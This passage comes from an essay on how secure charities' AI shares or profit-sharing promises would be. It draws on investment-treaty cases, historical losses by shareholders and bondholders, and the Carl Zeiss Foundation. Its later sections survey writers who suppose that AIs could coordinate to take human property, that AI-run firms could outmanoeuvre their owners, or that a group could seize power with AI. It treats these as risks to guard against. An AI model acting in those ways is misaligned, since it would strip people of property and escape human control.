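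The former Yukos shareholders are still trying to collect. Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) reported in October that two of the companies had gone to the Belgian courts to claim Russian assets at Euroclear, a firm that holds securities for banks and governments. Britain has reportedly frozen more than £25 billion of Russian state assets, but Jenner & Block's *The Yukos Saga Continues* casts doubt on whether those assets will reach commercial creditors while Ukraine has a claim to reparations. In Finland, another former Yukos investor and two other creditors are pursuing more than €25 billion from Russia and the gas company Gazprom, but there is far too little Russian property in the country to pay them (Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026)).

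Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, has done better because Venezuela owned valuable property in the United States. In 2016 a tribunal awarded Crystallex about $1.2 billion plus interest for the loss of a gold mine. Venezuela paid about $500 million and then stopped. Crystallex persuaded an American court that Venezuela controlled its state oil company so closely that the country's creditors could collect from the oil company's property, including the American refiner Citgo. The court approved the sale of Citgo's parent for $5.9 billion to a company backed by the hedge fund Elliott.

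The sale was still in dispute in December 2026. Appeal judges had seemed unwilling to overturn it at a hearing that autumn, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. But Gold Reserve, another mining company, had asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann 2026, *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction*). Crystallex has spent more than ten years trying to collect its award, even though there was a refinery company to sell.

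The American government would probably be a much better debtor than Russia or Venezuela. It normally pays judgments against it, and it owns commercial property all over the world.

### National security

A government that seized an AI company would almost certainly cite national security. The Takings Clause has no general exception for national security, but in a war the government may sometimes destroy property without paying. In 1941 the American army blew up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later held that it owed the owners nothing for the buildings. An army that wiped an AI company's servers before an enemy could capture them might rely on the same rule.

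Investment treaties often have a wider exception for security. In 2011 India cancelled a contract for satellite capacity with the company Devas, saying that its armed forces and other public services needed the radio spectrum. A tribunal accepted in 2016 that security justified taking 60% of the spectrum, but found that India had expropriated the other 40%. A tribunal could similarly accept the seizure of some parts of an AI company but not others. Taking a model that helps to design weapons is much easier to justify on security grounds than keeping the profits from office software.

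Some American agreements, including the trade agreement with South Korea, let each government decide for itself what its essential security requires. If a government invokes this essential security exception, the tribunal must find that it applies. If a Korean charity lost its shares when the US government took over an American AI company, the government could defeat the charity's treaty claim by invoking the exception.

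### Holding the shares abroad

Investors often hold shares through a company in another country to gain a treaty's protection. The Yukos claimants were companies from Cyprus and the Isle of Man, but Russian businessmen had owned them. The tribunal accepted them as foreign investors because, under the Energy Charter Treaty, a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated.

Whether a company can gain protection by moving its business under a foreign company depends heavily on when it moves. ExxonMobil put a Dutch company in charge of its Venezuelan oil projects in 2005 and 2006, and Venezuela expropriated them in 2007. The tribunal accepted the reorganisation as a way to seek protection against future disputes, but refused to hear complaints about taxes and royalties that predated it. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011,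 after Australia announced that it would require plain cigarette packaging. A tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganised.

General warnings about nationalisation, such as Alex Karp's, probably don't make a dispute foreseeable in this sense, since one tribunal required the dispute to be very likely, not just possible. But a charity that waited until Congress was about to vote on a seizure would be too late.

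An American charity would face other obstacles even if it moved early. The United States has no investment treaty of this kind with Britain, Germany or Japan. Its modern agreements usually let it refuse protection to a foreign company that Americans control and that does no substantial business in the company's home country. The charity would therefore gain little from a shell company in Singapore.

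A real Singaporean charity with its own staff and directors would have a better claim, though perhaps not if it had received the shares as a gift. In 2013 a tribunal rejected a Dutch company's claim over shares in a Kazakh bank because the company had contributed almost nothing for them and so had not made an investment. A charity could reduce this risk by buying some of its shares at the market price. But foreign ownership can worry a government, as it did when the Netherlands intervened at Nexperia.

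Dividing a gift among charities in several countries has similar limits. If American, Singaporean and Korean charities each own 3% of an American AI company, the US government can take all 9% at once. The foreign charities might bring treaty claims, and their governments might object on their behalf, but the charities would still have to collect any compensation from the United States. The charities would be better protected if they also owned shares in AI companies and chipmakers based in different countries, because no single government could seize all the shares.

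## What happened to shareholders and bondholders in wars and revolutions

A claim for compensation is worth something only if the new rulers will obey a court, and many twentieth-century wars and revolutions brought in rulers who wouldn't. Shareholders lost everything in some of these upheavals and eventually did well in others. How they fared depended more on who won than on how much the fighting destroyed.

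### Counting the markets that disappeared

*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share prices for 39 countries, going back to the 1920s. Earlier estimates of what shares earn had relied mostly on the United States, which had the most successful market. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, compared with a median of 0.8% elsewhere. At those rates, $100 grows in 75 years to about $2,350 in the United States and $180 in the typical other country, excluding dividends.

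Measured stock returns depend on how researchers treat markets that closed. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier draft, gives three versions of a world index. The version that counts each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35% a year. Linking prices across temporary closures, but leaving out markets that closed for good, reduces this to 4.86%. Including those markets and assuming their shareholders lost half their money reduces it to 4.74%.

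The published study assumed a 75% loss. *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2014) argues that this figure is too low and that shares in Russia after 1917 and China after 1949 were worth nothing.

Share prices gave little warning. Markets that later disappeared fell by 27% in the year before they closed, while those that later recovered fell by 16%. An owner who sold after a 27% fall would have saved most of her money, but she could hardly have told from prices alone whether her market would recover.

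The longest series, in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026), covers 126 years and 35 markets in detail. Shares beat government bonds in all 21 markets with continuous records since 1900. When a market closed during a war and later reopened, the series usually links the prices before and after. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2024) treats Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as total losses for both shareholders and bondholders. Both countries rejoin the index in the early 1990s, when their markets reopened.

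The series covers 23 markets from 1900, including Russia and China. Two total losses in roughly 2,800 years of combined market history imply about a 1.4% chance of losing everything in any 20-year period. Investment Officer reports that the 2026 edition adds a total loss in Russia in 2022, which raises the figure to about 2%. But these averages include long periods of peace, so they are a poor guide to what happens to owners when power changes hands by force.

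Stock exchange closures around the Second World War give a rough picture of what happened to shareholders. *The Nazis and the Stock Markets*, by the economist Bryan Taylor, lists 15 countries whose exchanges closed or stopped trading normally. Foreign armies occupied all or much of 13 of these countries. In nine of them, including Germany and Japan, shareholders could eventually trade again. In the other four, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania, communist governments ended share ownership for decades.

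Nine out of 13 is 69%, almost exactly the 70% chance of surviving that ownership had in the earlier comparison of promises and stakes. The match is a coincidence, and the 69% is a weak estimate because the four failures had the same cause.

### Russia, China and Cuba

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917. They nationalised the banks the next month, cancelled the state's debts in February 1918 and nationalised large industrial companies that June. Shareholders and bondholders both lost everything inside the country.

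Some foreign bondholders eventually received a little. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle claims that included the tsarist bonds, which many French families had bought. At an interest rate of 4%, even full repayment of face value after 80 years would have been worth only about 4% of the original sum. The 2013 edition of the yearbook put the actual loss for foreign holders of Russian and Chinese bonds at 99%.

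China's communists moved more slowly. In 1956 they turned most remaining private companies into joint ventures with the state and began paying the former owners 5% of the official valuation of their stakes each year. The payments stopped in 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, after the owners had received about half of that valuation. Counting 1949 as a total loss therefore slightly exaggerates what some Chinese owners lost.

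American owners settled with China in 1979 for $80.5 million on claims of about $197 million, or 41%, without interest. Allowing for 30 years of interest at 4%, the payment was worth about 13% of their original loss. China had a reason to settle because the United States released Chinese assets it had frozen in 1950 in return.

Cuba nationalised American companies in 1960, the year after Fidel Castro took power. An American commission later approved 5,913 claims worth about $1.9 billion, but Cuba paid none of them for more than 60 years. It did settle with several other countries, including Spain in 1986, for a small part of what their citizens had lost.

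The rum company Bacardi did much better than most Cuban firms. The family that owned it lost their Cuban distillery, but they already had plants in Mexico and Puerto Rico and had moved their trademarks abroad before the seizure. They rebuilt the business outside Cuba.

### Why shareholders did better than bondholders in Germany and Japan

German shareholders lost 88% of their money after inflation between 1939 and 1948, and Japanese shareholders lost 96%, according to Dimson and colleagues. From 1949 to 1959, German shares returned 4,373% and Japanese shares 1,565%. Someone who held $100 of German shares at the end of 1938 therefore had $12 ten years later but about $540 by the end of 1959. For Japanese shares, $100 fell to $4 and then rose to about $67. These figures apply only to an owner who reinvested every dividend and never had to sell.

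Shareholders would often have struggled to sell. Germany banned falls in share prices from January 1943, so buyers disappeared and trading largely stopped. Official figures show German shares losing 91% in 1948, but much of that loss had occurred years earlier and the price controls had hidden it. Japan's exchanges closed from September 1945 until May 1949, although people traded shares informally.

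Japanese government bonds lost 99% of their real value between 1939 and 1948. To see why bonds lose more value than shares, suppose a company has factories worth 100 million marks and owes bondholders 40 million. War destroys half the factories, and then all prices rise tenfold. The table gives values in millions of pre-war marks.

| | Before the war | After the destruction | After the inflation |
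|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Owed to bondholders | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Left for shareholders | 60 | 10 | 46 |

Without inflation, the shareholders would bear the whole loss from the destruction. Inflation moves most of it to the bondholders, because the surviving factories rise in price while the debt stays fixed in marks. The shareholders end up losing 23% and the bondholders 90%. Actual shareholders had lost far more than 23% by 1948, probably in part because nobody knew which companies the occupying powers would allow to recover.

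Germany's currency reform had the same effect as inflation. In June 1948 the western occupying powers introduced the Deutschmark and cut most private debts to one new mark for every ten old ones. They didn't convert the former government's bonds. A company's factories and machines were as useful as before, so its shareholders still owned something valuable once business revived.

During inflation, a promise to share profits would keep its value better than an ordinary bond, because the payments would rise with prices. But if the company delayed a payment it already owed, inflation or a currency reform could wipe out most of that payment's value too.

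The average also hides large differences between owners. The Nazi government forced Jewish shareholders to sell or surrender their shares, often before the war began. Białkowski and Ronn object to linking prices across such periods because this treats people who had lost their legal rights as if they had kept their shares until the market recovered. A government could likewise take one charity's AI shares without harming anyone else's, and the market index would show no loss.

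In Japan after the Second World War, controlling shareholders lost far more than small ones. A few families, including the Mitsui, had controlled much of industry through holding companies, and the American occupation blamed them for supporting the war. The occupation made them exchange their shares for government bonds that they couldn't sell for ten years, and inflation made the bonds almost worthless. Employees and the public bought the shares. A charity that chose the directors of a leading AI company could be forced to give up its shares in the same way, while a pension fund with 0.1% of the company would probably attract no attention.

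### The Carl Zeiss Foundation

In 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe created a foundation, the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, to own the optics company Carl Zeiss in Jena, Germany. He transferred his shares to it two years later, and in 1919 it also became the sole owner of the glassmaker Schott. Most of the profits went to the companies and their workers, and the foundation gave some of the rest to science and the people of Jena. By 1904, according to the foundation, it was giving the University of Jena more than the state did.

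The foundation lost control of its own rules before it lost any property. In 1933 the Nazis appointed a loyal party member as its commissioner. He rewrote Abbe's statute and removed a rule that protected employees regardless of their descent, religion or politics. Abbe's daughter was among those who resisted. The foundation restored the old statute in November 1945.

By then, the American army had occupied Jena and, in the summer of 1945, handed it to the Soviet army. Shortly before the handover, the Americans moved the managers of both companies and about 122 leading scientists and other staff, under military orders, to Heidenheim in the American zone. *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss Jena* (1970), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, records that the army wanted their help with the war against Japan. The Soviet authorities later shipped 94% of the equipment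 in Jena, and more than 300 employees, to the Soviet Union. In 1948 they expropriated what remained.

The foundation still had assets worth more than 30 million marks outside the Soviet zone, including a Schott factory in Bavaria. In February 1949, at the request of the Zeiss managers in Heidenheim, the state of Württemberg recognised the town as the foundation's new legal home. *Recent Cases*, a law journal's note on the dispute, adds that West Germany's parliament confirmed this in 1967. The evacuated staff built a new optics factory in nearby Oberkochen and a new glassworks in Mainz.

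East Germany kept making Zeiss instruments in Jena, and in 1951 it appointed new officers for its own "Carl Zeiss Foundation." From 1954 the two sides sued each other around the world over the name. In *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1968), an American trial court called the new Jena foundation a "sham" created for lawsuits abroad. It treated the American trademarks as property located in the United States, beyond the reach of a Soviet decree, and the appeals court upheld the western foundation's ownership.

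The outcome in Britain was less clear. *Das Zeiss-Urteil des House of Lords* (Feige and Reichrath, 1966), an article in an East German law journal, celebrated a ruling by Britain's highest court as a victory for Jena. The Chancery Division's *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. Rayner & Keeler Ltd. and Others (No. 3)* (1969) describes that ruling more narrowly, as a decision that the Jena side's lawyers had authority to sue. In 1971 the two sides agreed that each could use the Zeiss name in its own political bloc.

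After German reunification, the western companies took over the core businesses in Jena and the two foundations merged. Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) shows that the foundation still owns all the shares in both companies, and SCHOTT's *Carl Zeiss Foundation* explains that the foundation may not sell them. The ban on sales, the irrevocable ownership and the stated purpose survived the Nazis, the loss of the main factories and 40 years of division.

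The people Abbe wanted to help did less well. For decades, the western foundation could do little for the university and workers of Jena, across the border. It resumed funding research only in 2006, when the two companies began paying it dividends.

### What helped owners survive

Assets abroad saved Zeiss and Bacardi and also helped much smaller firms. After the Soviet Union took over Estonia, shareholders in an Estonian company met in Sweden and moved its headquarters there. A New York court then let them collect the company's bank deposit, although they hadn't followed every formality. Zeiss Ikon, a camera maker partly owned by the Zeiss foundation, could move more easily because its bylaws already allowed shareholders to meet in Stuttgart. They met there in 1948 and moved the company out of the Soviet zone. An AI company or charity could add a similar provision to its bylaws at almost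 no cost.

Foreign courts don't always protect such assets, however. In 1930 New York's highest court let the surviving directors of a nationalised Russian bank claim its American deposits. But when the United States recognised the Soviet government in 1933, the Soviets gave the US government their claims to Russian companies' American property, and the Supreme Court later let the US government collect. Governments can also seize enemy-owned assets in wartime. The United States seized Zeiss's American sales company in 1942 and sold it in 1960.

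A continuing legal order mattered even more. Japan kept most of its commercial law under occupation. West Germany kept the old civil code, company registers and most property rights, and its courts repeatedly recognised the Zeiss foundation in Heidenheim. The foundation is unusually good evidence because its founding documents were the same in both halves of Germany. It kept its property in the west but lost everything in the Soviet zone, so careful drafting made little difference where the new rulers rejected private ownership.

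Even a government that is friendly to property owners can take much of their wealth. In 1952 West Germany imposed a levy of half the net assets that people and companies had owned in 1948, mainly to help refugees and others who had lost their property. Owners could pay over about 30 years, so the levy became much easier to bear as the economy grew.

When the victors needed a company, its owners benefited only if the victors needed them too. The Soviet Union wanted Zeiss's technology as much as the Americans did, but it could take the machines and staff without the foundation that owned the company. As the Cold War began, the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to recover quickly as market economies, which gave it a reason to leave most shareholders in place. The Allies broke up the chemical company IG Farben, which had used slave labour at Auschwitz, yet its shareholders received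 shares in successors such as BASF and Bayer. Advanced AI could weaken this protection if new rulers no longer needed a company's people.

### How much the history can prove

Survivorship bias affects every estimate here because researchers have good data mainly for countries that stayed rich or became rich. LeCompte summarises a study of 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019 that tried to correct for this by including periods when markets closed. The study found a 12.1% chance that a shareholder would lose money after inflation over 30 years. But the sample still leaves out countries that never developed. Most of the losses also probably came from ordinary crashes and inflation.

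The number of independent cases is also tiny. The Soviet Union brought communism to most of eastern Europe and supported it in China and Cuba, so these more than half a dozen failures may be closer to one independent case. The recoveries in West Germany and Japan also had a common cause, since the United States occupied, protected and helped to rebuild both. If we count each superpower's influence as a single case, the 13 occupied countries provide about two observations. Two observations are too few to distinguish a 70% chance of survival from 40% or 90%.

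The case for spreading ownership across countries is stronger, because it doesn't require predicting who will win. Russia made up about 6% of the value of the world's stock markets at the start of 1900, and China about 0.3%. An investor who held every market in proportion to its value would have lost about 6% of her money if both had gone to zero, while one who owned only Russian shares would have lost everything. Spreading ownership across countries offers less protection with AI shares, because a few American companies are worth far more than their foreign rivals.

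## Whether ownership would still count after advanced AI

Past conquerors and revolutionaries still needed people's work, taxes and military service, but rulers with advanced AI might not. Some writers think today's shares will matter more than ever in that case, because income will go to whoever owns the machines. Others think people will lose the leverage that made governments and companies respect their property.

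### Why capital might matter more

Capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour mostly depend on each other today. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each one earns less and wages rise. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect robots to end this dependence, because a robot that needs no worker stays useful no matter how many others exist. Capital owners' share of national income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

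*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a model in which much depends on whether AI helps people or replaces them. Suppose people do an amount *H* of mental work and AI does an amount *A*. In a simple version where AI can fully replace people, people earn *H*/(*H* + *A*) of the income from mental work, while in a simple version where each needs the other, people earn *A*/(*H* + *A*). If AI does 99 times as much mental work as people, people earn 1% of that income in the first version and 99% in the second.

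Ownership is also much less equal than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. They think the figure for income could reach about 0.95 after full automation and keep rising. The highest on record for any country is 0.63.

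L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, adds that money would buy results more easily. A rich founder now struggles to find the most talented people, who may not want to work for him. After AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best research AI. A charity with AI shares could then sell a few and put thousands of copies to work on a disease.

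Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but in *Dos Capital* he lists several other premises that they leave unstated. Their conclusion requires that people, not AIs, go on owning most capital and can make sensible decisions about it when AIs are far smarter than they are. It also requires somebody to keep enforcing people's property rights, even over whole galaxies.

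### Why owners might lose their protection

Property has always depended on other people's cooperation. Before any states existed, communities and local leaders had to recognize it, as Myerson (2024) points out in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that modern states look after their citizens largely because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and police, and work as judges and officials, and they can refuse to do any of these things. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens with little consequence. Some oil-rich states already depend less on their people and tend to be less responsive to them.

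Rudolf's essay makes much the same argument, although readers often take it as advice to accumulate money. He later added a note saying his main point was that AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people. His best case resembles Norway, where oil wealth benefits everyone, but is richer, more unequal and more static. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their claims before AI makes them dispensable.

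Trammell and Patel reply that political power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may stay widespread after most people have stopped being economically useful. But they accept that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolution much more easily. A government that can detect unrest early could also stop people from using whatever destructive power they had. Their more convincing reply is that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep most of their income to encourage work.

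A newer critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weakness, since people who were losing their jobs and influence might use their remaining votes to slow AI down. The weakness would matter less if AI did most of the damage before voters noticed.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

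Taking property can be a bad idea even for someone strong enough to do it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution to take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would then trust property rights, and the economy would collapse, as Russia's did after the Bolsheviks seized businesses and crops. He therefore wants AIs to own property, so that they come to depend on the same property system that people do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that contract and property rights would make peaceful trade a better strategy for AIs than conflict, though they don't consider these rights a complete solution.

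The argument depends on AIs fearing that their own property would be taken next. Mowshowitz expects that AIs could instead agree to take human property while respecting each other's. People have often protected one group's property but not another's. In the mid-nineteenth century, Murtazashvili writes, settlers on American public land gained secure property rights while the federal government kept Native Americans' property insecure. The settlers' economy didn't collapse. Still, an AI that expects newer models to overtake it has some reason to want older owners protected.

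Other writers dismiss the idea that ownership would still count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares asserting legal ownership against a superintelligent AI to waving a note in crayon at the sea. Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, thinks that people who expect to trade AI shares for galaxies lack imagination. Probably the best reply comes from a commenter on his post. Developers now train AI to follow a written specification, which is unlikely to require it to obey every order from the chief executive. If the specification requires AI to obey the law, human property could survive because the AI itself upholds it. The specification therefore matters at least as much to a charity as the wording of its share certificate.

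### A group seizes power with AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Rudolf notes that fewer people would have to agree if AI ran the army, but that the AI's developers could also write limits on its orders into the code. He isn't sure whether coups would become easier overall.

A complete collapse of the legal order would reduce the value of promises and shares by the same proportion, but a group that seized power might enforce some claims and not others. If an AI company's leaders took over, most of their own wealth would probably be in its shares, so they would have a reason to keep its share register working. A charity with the same class of shares would benefit unless they singled it out. But they could cancel a profit-sharing contract without affecting anything they owned. Shares therefore have a slight advantage over a promise, unless the new rulers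 own none of the company.

Cash the charity has already spent does better than either. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that such a group will take everything. Shares the charity keeps must then more than double in value in the other half of cases to be worth more, on average, than money spent now. AI shares could easily do that, but some work, such as making a coup less likely, is useful only if done beforehand.

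### The company ignores its owners

Owners can lose control without anyone breaking the law. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by a forum writer called beren, makes this case while assuming that peace and markets continue. Managers already know far more about a company than its investors, who often own small parts of many companies and have little time for any one of them. If AIs ran a company, they would also think faster than its owners and might coordinate better with each other. A forum discussion of the French nobility imagines some nobles making law and finance so complex that the others lose out through due process instead of violence.

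Behar (2026), who defends shareholder activism, argues in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* that American regulators are already weakening shareholders' rights to vote, get information and raise concerns with management. If he is right, charities that rely on shares face a problem well before advanced AI arrives.

A profit-sharing promise works better in this situation if courts still function, because the charity can sue for an unpaid sum without proving that the directors breached their duties.

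O'Keefe and colleagues admit that courts might not function. They warn that a company with windfall profits could find loopholes, defeat every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. The Windfall Clause report suggests five remedies:

- choosing courts and laws with wide reach;
- choosing places where enforcement is reliable;
- giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company;
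- making the company pay their legal fees;
- giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court.

The clause would also reduce the company's power by taking some of its money, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect only a mild effect.

Giving the recipient access to the company's AI is the most original of these remedies, and it partly answers Leike's worry that the company would outspend everyone. But the company could still run more copies of the same model. If it spends $10 billion on computing power for the case and the recipient spends $10 million, it can run a thousand times as many. The contract should therefore promise the recipient computing power too. The company could also supply a weakened version or read the recipient's legal strategy, so an independent firm should run the model, or the recipient should use a rival company's model.

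The ownership stake could help a recipient prove what the company owes under the contract, because Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose. Even a small non-voting stake would be enough. None of the five remedies would force a company to pay if it could safely ignore every court, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that keeping the rule of law is too large a task for their proposal.

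### The value never leaves the company

Even an honest company might never pay out its gains. If reinvested money grows by 30% a year, directors can always argue that paying a dividend now would be wasteful. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people remain rich on paper while almost all economic activity goes into building computers and running AI for purposes that mean nothing to people.

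A promise based on profits can do better than shares here, because spending on buildings and chips reduces reported profits gradually. Suppose a company has $6 trillion a year left after its running costs and spends all of it on data centres that last six years. Its accounts spread the cost of each year's purchases over six years, so in the first year it deducts $1 trillion and reports a profit of $5 trillion. The table shows what the company would owe under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates if its income and world output stayed the same.

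| Year | Reported profit | Owed under the promise | Dividend on a 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 trillion | $770.8 billion | $0 |
| 2 | $4 trillion | $570.8 billion | $0 |
| 3 | $3 trillion | $370.8 billion | $0 |
| 4 | $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $0 |
| 5 | $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $0 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company would have to borrow money or build less to make these payments, which total about $1.9 trillion. The promise fails sooner if the company spends the money on research or training that it can deduct immediately. The shareholder can sell shares as long as somebody wants to buy them, and the new data centres may have made those shares much more valuable. A promise is therefore clearly better only if the company stops paying dividends and the charity can't sell.

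A company could also use its AI for things that never produce a profit, such as political influence or its founders' private projects. Neither a share of dividends nor a percentage of profits would capture that value. A promise of something other than money, such as 5% of the company's computing power for public purposes, might capture it. The OpenAI Foundation's right to use OpenAI's technology is a limited version of this.

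### Growth happens elsewhere

Owners can lose their economic importance even if they keep all their assets. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land, which was then the main form of capital. Beren argues that they lost their dominance, even where nobody took their land, because factories and railways created new fortunes. AI might likewise make new kinds of assets far more valuable than today's shares.

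He points out that if newcomers capture even a little of the economy in each round of growth, the old owners' part shrinks geometrically. Suppose a round is the time the economy takes to double. After five rounds, the economy is 32 times as large:

| Part of their share that old owners keep each round | Share of the economy after five rounds | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 30 times |
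| 90% | 59% | 19 times |
| 50% | 3% | The same |

Here the old owners start with the whole economy. Five doublings take about 117 years at 3% growth and 13 at 30%. Beren thinks that incumbents today probably keep less than half of the total value in each round. But he also expects people with large, well-invested fortunes to become much richer in absolute terms, which requires them to keep more than half.

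Being richer might not be enough to live well. If AI companies compete for energy and land, someone 19 times richer could buy less energy than before if its price rose thirtyfold. Kulveit and colleagues warn that in an extreme case, people could struggle to buy necessities even as the economy booms.

The history of the aristocracy doesn't settle whether ownership would still count after advanced AI. One commenter on beren's essay replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and others objected that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. More importantly, another commenter argued that the industrialists worked for themselves, while fully aligned AIs would work for their owners. By this argument, aristocrats with 60% of the capital would have kept their position if 60% of the industrialists had worked loyally for them.

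In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano likewise thinks that who owned what a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today, but that wealth held shortly after human-level AI arrives could matter for a very long time. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarises one reason: if AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so nobody overtakes anyone else.

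If the gains go to new industries, a transfer protects a charity better than a promise, because the charity can sell its shares and buy into those industries, while a promise from one company covers only that company. But the charity may not be able to buy into them. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely invest in them. Spending also reduces the charity's share of the economy, which would halve in about 14 years if its investments only kept pace with the economy and it spent 5% of its assets each year. A growth-linked security would pay even if all the gains went to new companies, as long as the issuer could still pay.

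### Shareholders as defenders of property

Alaskan voters have defended their public fund's payments, and millions of shareholders might likewise defend private shares, including those held by a charity. Trammell and Patel also argue that a government that wants power to remain widespread should spread ownership of capital, not just the income from it. When the state owns everything and sends people payments, they depend on its goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues likewise worry that redistribution gives the state economic power over its citizens.

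Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin offer a more precise version in *Endogenous Property Rights*. People with no power to block a decision may protect each other's property because each expects to suffer later if the others lose theirs. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara own ten shares each, and any two of them can vote to redistribute all 30. If Ann suggests that she and Ben take Cara's shares, Ben refuses, because Cara would then have nothing to lose and could offer to help Ann take most of Ben's shares in return for a few for herself. But if Ann and Ben could each veto any change that hurt them, they could safely take Cara's shares.

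Adding vetoes can therefore leave people without one less protected. This is a reason to be cautious about special rights like the OpenAI Foundation's, which help the Foundation defend itself but give it less reason to defend ordinary shareholders.

Wide ownership has several weak points of its own:

- **Small stakes:** The 5% gift that OpenAI discussed with the American government was worth about $125 per person, which is hardly enough to make anyone protest. A stake that paid most of a family's living costs would be very different.
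- **Sales:** People who need money will sell, and large investors often earn higher returns, so ownership would tend to become concentrated again. In 2022, 42% of Americans still owned no shares at all.
- **Selective seizure:** Voters could protect their own shares and still take those of billionaires, foreigners or an unpopular charity. Mowshowitz expects a democracy with extreme inequality to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes.
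- **Powerless owners:** Millions of shareholders protect property only if a government needs their votes, work or obedience. If AI makes all three unnecessary, their number stops mattering.

The last weakness is the most serious because the protection could fail just when the windfall arrives. The risk is smaller if people receive shares while governments still depend on them, because they could then use their votes to demand AI systems that uphold the law and an army that no small group can command. Transferring shares now can give voters a stake to defend, while a promise gives them much less to defend until the money arrives, unless they already hold an enforceable right to it.
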